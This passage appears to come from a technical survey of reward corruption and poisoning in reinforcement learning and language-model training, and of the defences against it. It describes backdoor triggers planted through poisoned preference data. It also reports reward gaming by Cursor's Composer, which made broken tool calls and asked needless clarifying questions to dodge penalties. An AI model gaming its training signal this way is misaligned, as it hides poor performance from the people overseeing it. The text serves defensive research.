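Reward models disagree about ordinary answers too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several output layers on the same data and found that their scores differed on standard benchmark answers about chat, safety and reasoning. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, two reward models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time, before training had pushed the language model toward strange outputs. A strict threshold on disagreement would therefore reject many normal answers.

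Counts from a related task allow a rough estimate of both error rates. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models graded about 1,000 short answers against a pass mark. They disagreed on 155 answers and were all wrong on 89. One of the three, a GPT model, made 154 errors, 65 of them on answers where the graders disagreed. Flagging every disagreement would have caught 42% of that grader's errors and rejected about 11% of its correct verdicts. These were graders rather than reward models, and no language model was being trained on their scores. Such training would probably lower the catch rate, because the language model would learn to exploit the errors that all the graders share, which the filter misses.

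None of these experiments measures how often an answer that is both novel and good causes disagreement. Disagreement is likely, because members have little data on such answers and nothing forces them to extrapolate alike. *DARC* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from one reward model, by rewriting an answer in a different style and measuring how much the score changes. Some of its false alarms came from harmless changes to headings, bullet points or polite phrases, although people agreed about the content. It also missed some answers that people disagreed about, such as ones that broke off early, because they were still incomplete after restyling.

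The harm from false rejections depends on how the system uses the scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n sampling with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. It argues that wrongly accepted answers limit quality, whereas wrongly rejected ones only mean drawing more samples. If 10% of answers are good, and the reward model accepts all of them along with 5% of the bad ones, then 69% of accepted answers are good, however many samples the system draws. A disagreement rule that lowers the share of bad answers accepted from 5% to 1%, but also rejects 30% of the good ones, would raise the share of accepted answers that are good to 89%.

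The asymmetry is only partial, because rejecting good answers also lowers the share of accepted answers that are good if any bad ones get through. The argument is weaker still for reinforcement learning. If the filter always rejects one kind of good answer, the language model never gets a reward for that kind, however many it samples.

### Outliers in a reward model's internal representation

A detector can check whether an answer looks unfamiliar to one reward model instead of comparing several scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this for best-of-n sampling. Its detector flagged a wrong maths answer at the 99.8th percentile, but probably because the answer ignored the usual format, so a wrong answer in the right format might not have been flagged.

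*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for use during training. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from these alone. A term in the training loss penalises storing information, so the model tends to drop details that don't help predict which answers people prefer, such as length.

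The test works as follows:

1. Collect the internal representations of answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new answer, with representation s, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Flag the answer if a D² this large would occur less than 1% of the time among the original answers, assuming that their representations follow a normal distribution.
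4. Track the share of flagged answers as training proceeds.

The Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. If one number normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 in the first alone gives a distance of 0.5, while the same deviation in the second alone gives a distance of 5. With 128 numbers, the squared distance D² averages 128 for the original answers, and the test flags anything above about 168.

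Miao and colleagues tried this on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled an answer as reward hacking if it repeated itself heavily, was needlessly cautious or strayed from the question. In their plots, these answers lie far from the original model's answers, while most other answers from the trained model stay close. Straight-line distance did not separate the two groups well.

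The researchers do not report a catch rate or a false rejection rate. The 1% threshold sets a nominal false rejection rate only for answers like those the model wrote before training, not for good answers of a new kind. Even for the original answers, the true rate may exceed 1%, because the researchers remove extreme representations before calculating μ and Σ. This narrows the accepted region, much as the running average filter narrows its own band. GPT-4's three criteria also leave out factual errors, so a false statement in a normal style could pass the test and still count as normal in the evaluation.

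The share of flagged answers can serve as an alarm for the whole run. It stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers began to appear. Stopping training at that point improved a standard reward model's results more than a KL penalty did. The learner can also subtract a multiple of the distance D from every reward, which discourages unusual answers without needing a threshold. But the test needs InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably indicate reward hacking. An operator therefore cannot simply add the test to an existing system.

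InfoRM also did better than ensembles in direct comparisons. For Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the model trained with InfoRM in 49.2% of cases and the answer from the model trained on the ensemble mean in 15.3%, and called the rest ties. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 34.8% and 22.0%. The ensembles appear to have run without a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues found ensembles need in PPO, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

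### When some of the preference data are poisoned

The evidence so far concerns data that no one has tampered with, or labels reversed at random. A poisoning attacker can instead concentrate a few false labels on one target, as the action evasion attack does with its false rewards. If the attacker falsifies every comparison that contains a certain phrase, the reward model has no correctly labeled examples of that phrase to learn from. The gains Coste and colleagues found under label noise are therefore not evidence of protection against poisoning.

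Ordinary testing may not reveal that a reward model has been poisoned. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) trained reward models to favour harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on clean data was right on 73% of normal test comparisons, and poisoned models kept their accuracy on these even when 10% of the training data had been altered. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that planted a backdoor by poisoning only 0.5% of the preference data, although the language model in that attack learned directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

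Checking the scores of the training pairs does not help much either. *The Alignment Illusion* tested score-based detectors, which caught at most 8.6% of poisoned image pairs. One of them looked for pairs with an unusually small or reversed score gap. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it caught 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, slightly fewer than random flagging would.

If all members of an ensemble learn from the same poisoned data, they will probably agree about the trigger. A possible remedy is to split the data into separate shares and train each member on one of them, so that each false label reaches only one member. If the poison is confined to a single share, the scores for a triggered answer may look like those for answer A above, with one at 3.0 and the others near 0.5. The median would then stay near 0.5, and a disagreement threshold would flag the answer.

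The median guarantees little protection. It stays within the range of the clean members' scores if the attacker has corrupted at most two of five members, or nine of 20. In the worst case, one false label corrupts one member, so the guarantee for 20 members covers only nine false labels. If an attacker poisons 10% of 46,000 comparisons at random, each of the 20 shares contains about 230 false labels, and every member may learn the trigger.

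Practical attacks can fall well short of this worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 language models, using a defence that divides the training data, after an attacker had altered 10% of all the preference data. The members voted on each word or word fragment of the output. The attack targeted particular topics or names, and its success rates for a language model of about 1 billion parameters at the lower of two randomness settings were:

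| Target | Single model | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.08% | 0.00% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.56% |
| Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% |

Voting may account for part of the drop, since an attack that sways each member only some of the time will rarely sway a majority at once. The members were language models that generate text, not reward models, and the test measured the result of the vote rather than using disagreement as a warning. The test therefore doesn't show how often disagreement would catch poisoned rewards.

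Splitting the data also weakens each member. Coste and colleagues gave all five members the full dataset because reward models trained on less data made more errors and led to worse results. Dividing their 46,000 comparisons among 20 members would leave each with 2,300. Weaker members would disagree more often about ordinary answers, so an operator would have to raise the disagreement threshold or accept more false alarms.

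## Confirming rewards from an independent source

Reward models that learn from the same data can share a mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it. A second report of the reward helps only if whatever corrupted the first could not also corrupt the second. An independent report may come from another sensor, a person or a paid audit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) works out when a learner needs such reports and how many are enough.

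### What the reward stream can hide

Everitt and colleagues start from a task with a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. They add a corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent receives. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward, and leaves other rewards unchanged. Because the function is fixed, the robot receives the same false 1 on every visit, so going back does not expose the fault.

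Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.9 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0.1 and 0.8, with a faulty sensor that reports 1 − r in place of r. The robot receives the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Its true reward per step is 0.9 or 0.1 if it stays in the shower, and 0.2 or 0.8 if it stays in the kitchen. The true rewards in the two cases always add up to 1 per step, so the better the robot does in one case, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that if any corruption function is possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

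A learner can detect corruption from the reward stream only if it also knows something about the task or the fault. A range check uses the known limits on the task's rewards. A median requires most rewards for the same state and action to be true, and a running average filter requires true rewards to stay close to recent ones.

Even under reasonable assumptions about corruption, a learner can fail to find the states with high true rewards. Everitt and colleagues consider tasks in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Suppose there are 100 states, and the learner visits them all and settles in the one with the highest reported reward. The same reports could come from a task in which that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state with the lowest reported reward has a true reward of 1. Only those two reports would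 be false, yet the learner would receive 0.99 less than it could at every step. A Bayesian learner that treats reported rewards only as evidence of the true rewards can do just as badly, because nothing it observes shows which two states are corrupt.

### Reports from other states

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If being in the shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, every report the robot gets about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled reinforcement learning for a setting where the agent also receives reports about states it is not in. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful. In this model, whether a report is false depends on where the agent receives it.

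Suppose the agent receives false reports in at most q places. If it collects reports about the shower in more than 2q places, the true reports, which all agree, outnumber the false ones, so the majority value is correct. For example, if q = 2 and the reports from five places are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the true reward must be 0. With only four places, two false reports could tie with two true ones. A single report is enough if the agent receives it somewhere safe, such as the laboratory of the robot's builders.

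When every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The proof uses an agent that moves at random, so its upper bound on this time is very large. For 10 states, 4 actions and an average of at most 5 steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that planned its route should need far fewer steps.

Everitt and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback against these conditions. Ordinary rewards fail them as soon as one state may be corrupt. Inferring rewards from a person's actions works somewhat better, but those actions mostly inform the agent about nearby states, so it may have too few states to compare. Occasional careful evaluations by people fit the conditions well if the agent can receive them in a safe place.

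### What the vote assumes

Everitt and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, the vote catches every corrupted reward and rejects no correct ones. They did not test the vote. Their simulations tested quantilisation, a fallback for agents with no second report, in which the agent picks at random among the states with high reported rewards rather than always choosing the highest.

On a 25-tile grid, four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and another had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning earned an average true reward of 0.009 per step, compared with 0.765 for the best quantilising agent. With only one good tile, the best quantilising agent earned 0.378. Quantilisation works when good states outnumber corrupt ones, but it does not identify which rewards are false.

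The limit q is hard to justify in practice because sources can fail together. If each of five reports is false 10% of the time, independently of the others, most of them are false only 0.9% of the time. If all five pass through one network link, and an attacker controls that link 10% of the time, a majority vote can fail 10% of the time.

The majority vote also requires true reports to agree exactly, but real measurements vary. Five true reports might be 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.55, which gives no value a majority. A learner can use the median instead. If two of the five reports are false, the median still falls within the range of the three true ones. The same holds for the median of five reward models.

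Finally, the proof assumes that the corruption never changes, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. An attacker who can also falsify the state could make a true report about the kitchen look like one about the shower. Everitt and colleagues leave removing these three restrictions as open problems.

### Buying a limited number of checks

Independent reports often take money or time to obtain, so a learner may be able to get only some of them. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in bandits, the one-state form of reinforcement learning. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The attacker sees the action and the true reward and can report any other number in that range, so a range check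 would not detect the change. In any round, however, the learner can obtain the true reward through a secure channel or an audit.

Without such checks, an attacker needs few false rewards because, as in the action evasion attack, the learner soon avoids the actions whose rewards are falsified. Rangi and colleagues prove that the number of false rewards needed grows only logarithmically with T.

The simplest defence that Rangi and colleagues propose, Secure-ETC, checks every reward until it has identified the best action with confidence 1 − 1/T. It then takes that action in every remaining round and ignores the rewards. False rewards have no effect because the learner uses only checked ones. Each action that earns Δ less on average than the best one adds on the order of (log T)/Δ² checks and (log T)/Δ regret, which is the same order of regret as a good learner achieves without an attack. Rangi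 and colleagues also prove that no learner under attack can achieve this order of regret if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T.

Secure-ETC may, with a small probability, keep exploring until the end. Secure-UCB avoids a separate exploration phase. It checks each action once, then repeats these steps, where N is the number of checked rewards for an action and μ̂ is their average:

1. Choose the action with the highest μ̂ + √(400 ln T/N).
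2. Estimate the gap Δ̂ between the best action and its closest rival. To be cautious, subtract √(3 ln T/N) from the best action's average and add the same margin, with the rival's own N, to the rival's average. If the result is negative, use zero.
3. If N ≤ 1200 ln T/Δ̂² for the chosen action, check the reward and update the action's average. A gap of zero always leads to a check.
4. Otherwise, ignore the reward.

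The number of checks grows slowly with T, but the constants are large. For two actions whose measured averages stay close to the true ones, these formulas give roughly the following numbers of checks:

| Gap between the actions | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 106,000 (11%) | 142,000 (0.14%) |
| 0.1 | Every round | 3.5 million (3.5%) |

Much of this is because the proof is conservative. If the learner knew in advance that the gap was 0.1, it could identify the better action with about 2,800 checks of each, with the same confidence over a million rounds. This figure follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages.

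A fixed budget of B checks cannot fully protect a learner against an unlimited attacker. With K actions and T rounds, the worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). For 10 actions, 1,000 checks and a million rounds, that is about 100,000, ignoring constants. With 100 checks per action, the learner cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than 0.1 between the actions' mean rewards, so it may choose the wrong action and lose 0.1 per round. Halving this bound takes four times as many checks.

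A fixed budget of checks is more useful when the attacker's budget is also limited. Secure-BARBAR uses its checks first, then clips each action's later average to a band around the checked average. This resembles a range check with limits learned from trusted data. If C is the total size of the attacker's changes, T is the number of rounds and B is the number of checks, the attack adds regret of order min(C, T/√B), ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only when C exceeds 10,000. The result requires the attacker to choose each change before seeing the learner's action. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar guarantee against an attacker who sees the action first, but the learner has to know C.

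These results rest on proofs, with no experiments in the main text, and Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to full reinforcement learning for later work. One obstacle is the number of checks, since 2,800 for each of 4,000 state-action pairs would total about 11 million. Another is that a learner that ignores unchecked rewards won't notice when the best action changes. Occasional random checks would at least help it notice new corruption. If 1% of rewards are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false reward.

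### Comparing rewards across environments

Rewards can also be compared with those from other copies of the task. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) propose training the agent in several environments, on the assumption that an attacker cannot poison all the rewards in all of them. They divide the variance of the rewards across environments by the variance expected without an attack. If the ratio exceeds a threshold h, they conclude that someone has poisoned the rewards.

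Suppose the expected rewards in five environments are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which have a variance of 0.005. If an attacker changes one of the 1.0s to 2.0, the variance rises to 0.205, and the ratio of the new variance to the expected variance is 41. If the attacker adds 1 to all five rewards, the variance does not change and the ratio stays at 1.

The threshold also has to allow for ordinary variation. If genuine rewards in the five environments are independent and normally distributed with the expected variance, h = 2 gives a false alarm in 9% of comparisons and h = 3 in 1.7%. An alarm does not show which environment is at fault, but the formula already uses the expected reward in each environment, so an operator who knows those values could find the faulty one by comparing each reported reward with its expected value.

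Bouhaddi and Adi also average the critics' estimates across environments to dilute the attack. With five equally weighted environments, a false bonus of 100 in one of them still raises the average by 20. A median would limit the damage better, but only if the environments have similar rewards.

The paper reports no experimental results for this proposal, so it gives no catch rate, false rejection rate or final score. Its introduction mentions experimental results, but its conclusion lists experiments as future work.

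### Tasks that are hard to poison

The structure of a task sometimes provides the cross-check. The lower bound in ε describes the task most favorable to an attacker, whereas Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test individual tasks. They study linear tasks, in which each action in each state has a list of known features and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The features determine the transition probabilities in a similar way.

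Their test takes the policy the attacker wants and looks for alternative reward weights that meet three conditions:

- In every state this policy visits, its action is better than any other by at least a margin m.
- The rewards for the policy's own actions keep their true values.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

Finding the largest possible m is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. If m is positive, an attacker can impose the policy at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If m is zero or negative, the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even when the learner has no defence.

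The second condition is what keeps an attack cheap, because the attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the desired policy.

Consider one state with two actions, A and B, and a single feature, which is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The reward is the feature times a weight of 0.8, so A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.8. An attacker wants the learner to prefer A. Keeping A's reward at 0.4 requires a weight of 0.8, so B still earns 0.8 and m, A's margin over B, is −0.4. False reports of 0 for B would lower the learner's estimate of the weight for a while, but every true reward of 0.4 for A would raise it again. If A and B had separate features, the attacker could lower B's reward to 0 without affecting A's, and m would be 0.4. Shared features protect the learner because a reward for one action is also evidence about the other, as long as the true rewards are linear in the features.

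Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. None of them is linear, so the researchers first trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear. Different training runs found different features, and the test rated some versions of the same task vulnerable and others resistant. The researchers collected 100 versions with each rating and attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the prediction was right, judged by whether the agent learned the attacker's policy:

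| Task | Rated vulnerable, attack succeeded | Rated resistant, attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

When the researchers instead judged success by whether the attacker's changes tapered off, the predictions were right in 100% of vulnerable cases and 92% to 95% of resistant ones.

A defender depends on the "resistant" rating, which is the less reliable of the two. The attack succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases rated resistant. The researchers also warn that a rating for the linear version may not hold for the original task. Each rating covers only one policy that an attacker might want, so a task that resists one attack may be open to another.

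### A repeated game between attacker and defence

An attacker who watches the defence can switch methods when one stops working. A defender can respond by working out the attacker's goal, as Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) do in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the attacker makes the smallest change to the reward function, measured by the sum of squared changes, needed to make a chosen policy best by a given margin.

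Suppose three actions truly earn 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the first to appear best by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this raises the first reward to 0.75, lowers the second to 0.65 and leaves the third unchanged. A defender who knows the margin can partly reverse this change. The first action now looks best, so it must be the one the attacker wants. The second trails it by exactly 0.1, which suggests that the attacker changed its reward. The third trails by more, so its reward must be genuine. The true rewards of the first two are therefore 0.75 − x and 0.65 + x, for some x ≥ 0.

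Choosing each of these two actions half the time earns 0.70 on average, whatever x is. An undefended learner would earn 0.5. If there were no attack and the second action trailed by 0.1 by chance, the same strategy would reduce the defender's average reward by 0.05.

A defender who does not know the margin can instead guard against every margin up to an assumed upper limit. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023), the attacker picks a margin each round and alters the reward function. The defender picks an assumed margin at the same time, then uses it to compute a policy from the altered rewards. The defender then learns that policy's true score, while the attacker learns the policy and how the defender chose the assumed margin.

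The defence, Exp3-DARP, keeps a probability for each margin it might assume and raises the probabilities of those that score well. With D possible margins, its regret relative to the best single margin in hindsight is of order √(TD ln D) after T rounds. For 20 margins and scores from 0 to 1, that averages about 0.08 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.008 over a million, ignoring constants. When the true rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds, no defence can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. Even with low regret, the defender may fall well short of the best policy, because the best single margin may also fall short of it.

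Nika and colleagues prove that a defender with more information can have lower regret. If the true reward functions come from a fixed distribution, and the defender sees both the reward function and the attacker's strategy after each round, a second algorithm has regret of order log T against an attacker who never changes the margin, and about T^(1/3) against some attackers who learn. For 10,000 rounds, these are about 9 and 22, compared with 100 for √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

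Learners that use less information can have regret proportional to T. A learner with no defence adopts the attacker's policy in every round. A learner that ignores the altered rewards and relies on past true rewards misses what the altered rewards reveal about the current round. Even a learner that uses both can fail if the attacker switches between two attack methods, because the same altered rewards could then have come from different true ones.

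In a simulated navigation task with nine states and two actions, a learner that ignored the altered rewards had to choose among 512 policies, and its regret began to level off only late in a run of 10,000 rounds. Exp3-DARP chose among only 20 margins, and its regret levelled off much sooner. The regret of an undefended learner, and of one that always assumed a margin of 0.5, kept growing steadily. The plotted regret is averaged over five runs.

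This defense depends on the attacker making the smallest possible change. In the three-action example, an attacker could report 0.3 for the second action instead of 0.65. No action would then trail by exactly 0.1, and a defender who assumed that margin would treat every reward as genuine. The defender also needs the true score of every policy it tries, which is itself a form of independent check. Finally, it needs to see the whole altered reward function at once, but an online learner normally receives one reward at a time.

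### Training against simulated attackers

A learner can also train against simulated attackers instead of relying on a formula for their behaviour. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the transformer's true reward, while the transformer learns to predict the best action from a record of past actions and corrupted rewards. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed and only the record grows, so there is no critic for a false reward to damage.

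The independent information comes from the trainers, who must know the best action in every training task. Replacing 30% of these best actions with the second-best ones raised the transformer's regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

The main test was a bandit with five actions and 500 steps, in which the attacker corrupted 40% of the rewards. The table gives the total regret, so lower is better:

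| Learner | No attack | Random attack | Attacker trained against this type of learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Transformer without this training | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit methods, and the table includes a version of each that resists corruption. Under a trained attack, the adversarially trained transformer had less than a third of the regret of the best of these methods. Without an attack, its regret was about 50% higher than that of ordinary Thompson sampling, and under a random attack it had the highest regret in the table. Its advantage under the trained attack probably comes in part from having learned which rewards are plausible in this family of tasks,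 so it may do less well on other kinds of tasks.

The transformer's protection depends on the kind of attacker it was trained against. The attackers in the table add a fixed amount to each action's reward. An adaptive attacker instead bases each false reward on the agent's past behaviour, and it raised the regret of a transformer trained only on fixed attacks from 22.8 to 88.1, no better than the 85.1 of trimmed-mean UCB. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret under adaptive attacks to 37.1, but raised it to 38.0 under fixed attacks and to 21.3 with clean rewards.

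The advantage was smaller in tasks with several states. In a small grid world, again with 40% of rewards corrupted, the adversarially trained transformer earned an average of 242 per episode against its own attacker. Natural policy gradient earned 229 against its own attacker, after 100 episodes of practice in the same grid. With clean rewards, the transformer earned 267, about 13% less than the 307 earned by the version without adversarial training.

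## Coding assistants and chatbots that learn from their users

A learner with a secure channel can obtain a true reward on request, but nobody can audit the millions of reactions that users give a coding assistant or chatbot every day. A developer who deletes a suggested edit may have found a bug or simply changed plans, and a thumbs-up may reward accuracy or flattery. Cursor and Meta have described how they train language models on such reactions, and OpenAI has explained how an update that used such feedback went wrong.

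### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a developer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in 2026 how the company trains Composer on its users' responses. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's servers convert these responses into rewards.
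2. After collecting billions of tokens (words or word fragments) of interactions, the training system adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from its own engineers' coding sessions.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the training data stays close to the behaviour of the version being trained. With older data, the model would be more likely to overdo a behaviour that had already stopped helping.

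Individual reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Suppose each reaction scores +1 or −1 almost at random. The average of 100 reactions has a standard error of 0.1, which would hide an improvement of 0.02. With 40,000 reactions, the standard error drops to 0.005 and the improvement is visible. But if users overrate some habit by 0.1 on average, a larger batch won't reduce that bias.

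Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. Code from the improved version stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would equal twice its standard error with about 3,700 independent edits per version, so chance is an unlikely explanation at Cursor's scale. The test does not show how much of the gain came from any particular signal or filter.

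### How discarding broken tool calls backfired

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. A call is invalid, and fails, if it has the wrong format or names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls.

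Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call fails for certain, but if the filter discards the example, it costs nothing. The table compares the two choices at other chances of success, with illustrative rewards throughout:

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored −1 |
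|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Broken calls can become more common even if training never rewards them. Honest attempts at a hard task lose reward on average, so each update makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Under the rewards in the table, scoring them −1 makes an honest attempt the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. With a smaller penalty, such as −0.5, a broken call would still be the better choice on tasks where an honest attempt has less than a 25% chance of success.

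Many learners subtract the average reward from every reward before an update. This can make this kind of filter more harmful, because discarding an example then has the same effect as giving it an average reward. Suppose the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, so that the average reward is 0. The model does better by breaking its calls on every task where its chance of success is below 50%. Once it does, only the easier half of the tasks remain in the data. Their average success rate is 75%, so the break-even point rises to 75%, and the next round raises it to 87.5%. Comparing each attempt with the expected reward for that task, as a critic can, would remove this incentive. Jackson and colleagues do not say which comparison Cursor used.

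The average training reward can rise even as the model completes fewer tasks. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns -1, and the model has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. If it attempts everything, it succeeds on 55% of tasks and earns an average reward of 0.1. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks and those examples are discarded, it succeeds on only 45% of tasks, but the average reward in the remaining data rises to 0.8. Tracking the number of discarded examples alongside the average reward would reveal the change.

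### When discarding is safe

Discarding examples is safe only if, in any given situation, the chance that an example is discarded doesn't depend on what the model does. If a network fault deletes 5% of examples at random, the model learns a little more slowly. But if the fault occurs only during long tests, the model can learn to start a long test whenever it is likely to fail, so that the failure may be discarded.

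Several filters from earlier sections break this condition. The running average filter in the radio controller rejects a reward because the agent has found a much better setting. A rule that rejects answers when reward models disagree lets a language model avoid a low score by writing something the reward models will disagree about. Gao and colleagues' football robot earned no progress reward when it lost sight of the ball, which could have encouraged it to look away whenever the ball was rolling the wrong way. Their extra penalty for not seeing the ball counteracts that incentive.

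Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice in simulated training. Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length. This gives a model an incentive to run past the limit to avoid a bad score, and Cursor cites one study in which the exclusion made outputs grow too quickly. Other studies had mixed results. Cursor found no benefit in small trials and kept these attempts in the training data.

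An operator can meet the condition by deciding before the model acts what to exclude, for example by ignoring all feedback from an account already under suspicion. If the reason for exclusion arises during the attempt, the operator needs to know what caused the problem. An outage at Cursor's end that breaks a valid call is a good reason to discard the example, because scoring it −1 would penalize the model for a fault it did not cause.

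### Questions that avoided a penalty

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a response without an edit could not lose reward for bad code. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had begun to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The filter discarded nothing here, but asking a question let the model avoid losing reward, just as a broken call did when it was discarded.

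A flat penalty on questions would be a poor fix, because a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. Suppose an immediate edit has a 20% chance of success and the user's answer would raise it to 80%. Under the illustrative rewards, asking and then editing averages 0.6, compared with −0.6 for editing at once. If the reward for a question included the result of the later edit, minus a small penalty for the delay, training would favour only useful questions. Jackson and colleagues changed their reward function to stabilise the behaviour but do not explain how.

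They found the problem by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, which would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. No check on individual rewards could have found it, since every reward followed the formula. Comparing each version only with the previous one might also have missed it. If the editing rate fell by 2% per cycle, each release would look almost normal, but with a release every five hours, the rate would halve in a week. Comparing the current version with one from a week or a month earlier would show the decline.

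Cursor's autocomplete system, Tab, shows how a zero reward can work as intended. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. Showing nothing therefore earns more than a suggestion when p is below 25%, which is what the designers want. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

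Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each training cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the net reduction was almost entirely in suggestions that users would have rejected.

Cursor has since added feedback on individual mistakes. In a long session, one failed tool call among hundreds of valid actions may barely affect the final reward, as i-SCOOP explains. To train Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a reminder of which tools exist. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to respond without the hint as it would with it. This correction does not depend on the reward for the whole session, but Cursor still has to identify the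 turns that need a hint.

### When many users reward the wrong thing

Cursor's engineers could repair both loopholes because they knew what they wanted the model to do. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, since users trying to get work done will notice it. That works only if users dislike the behaviour, because if they like it, their honest reactions reinforce it even when it is harmful.

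*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance of a reaction, using a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. They then trained a language model on a reward that combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety.

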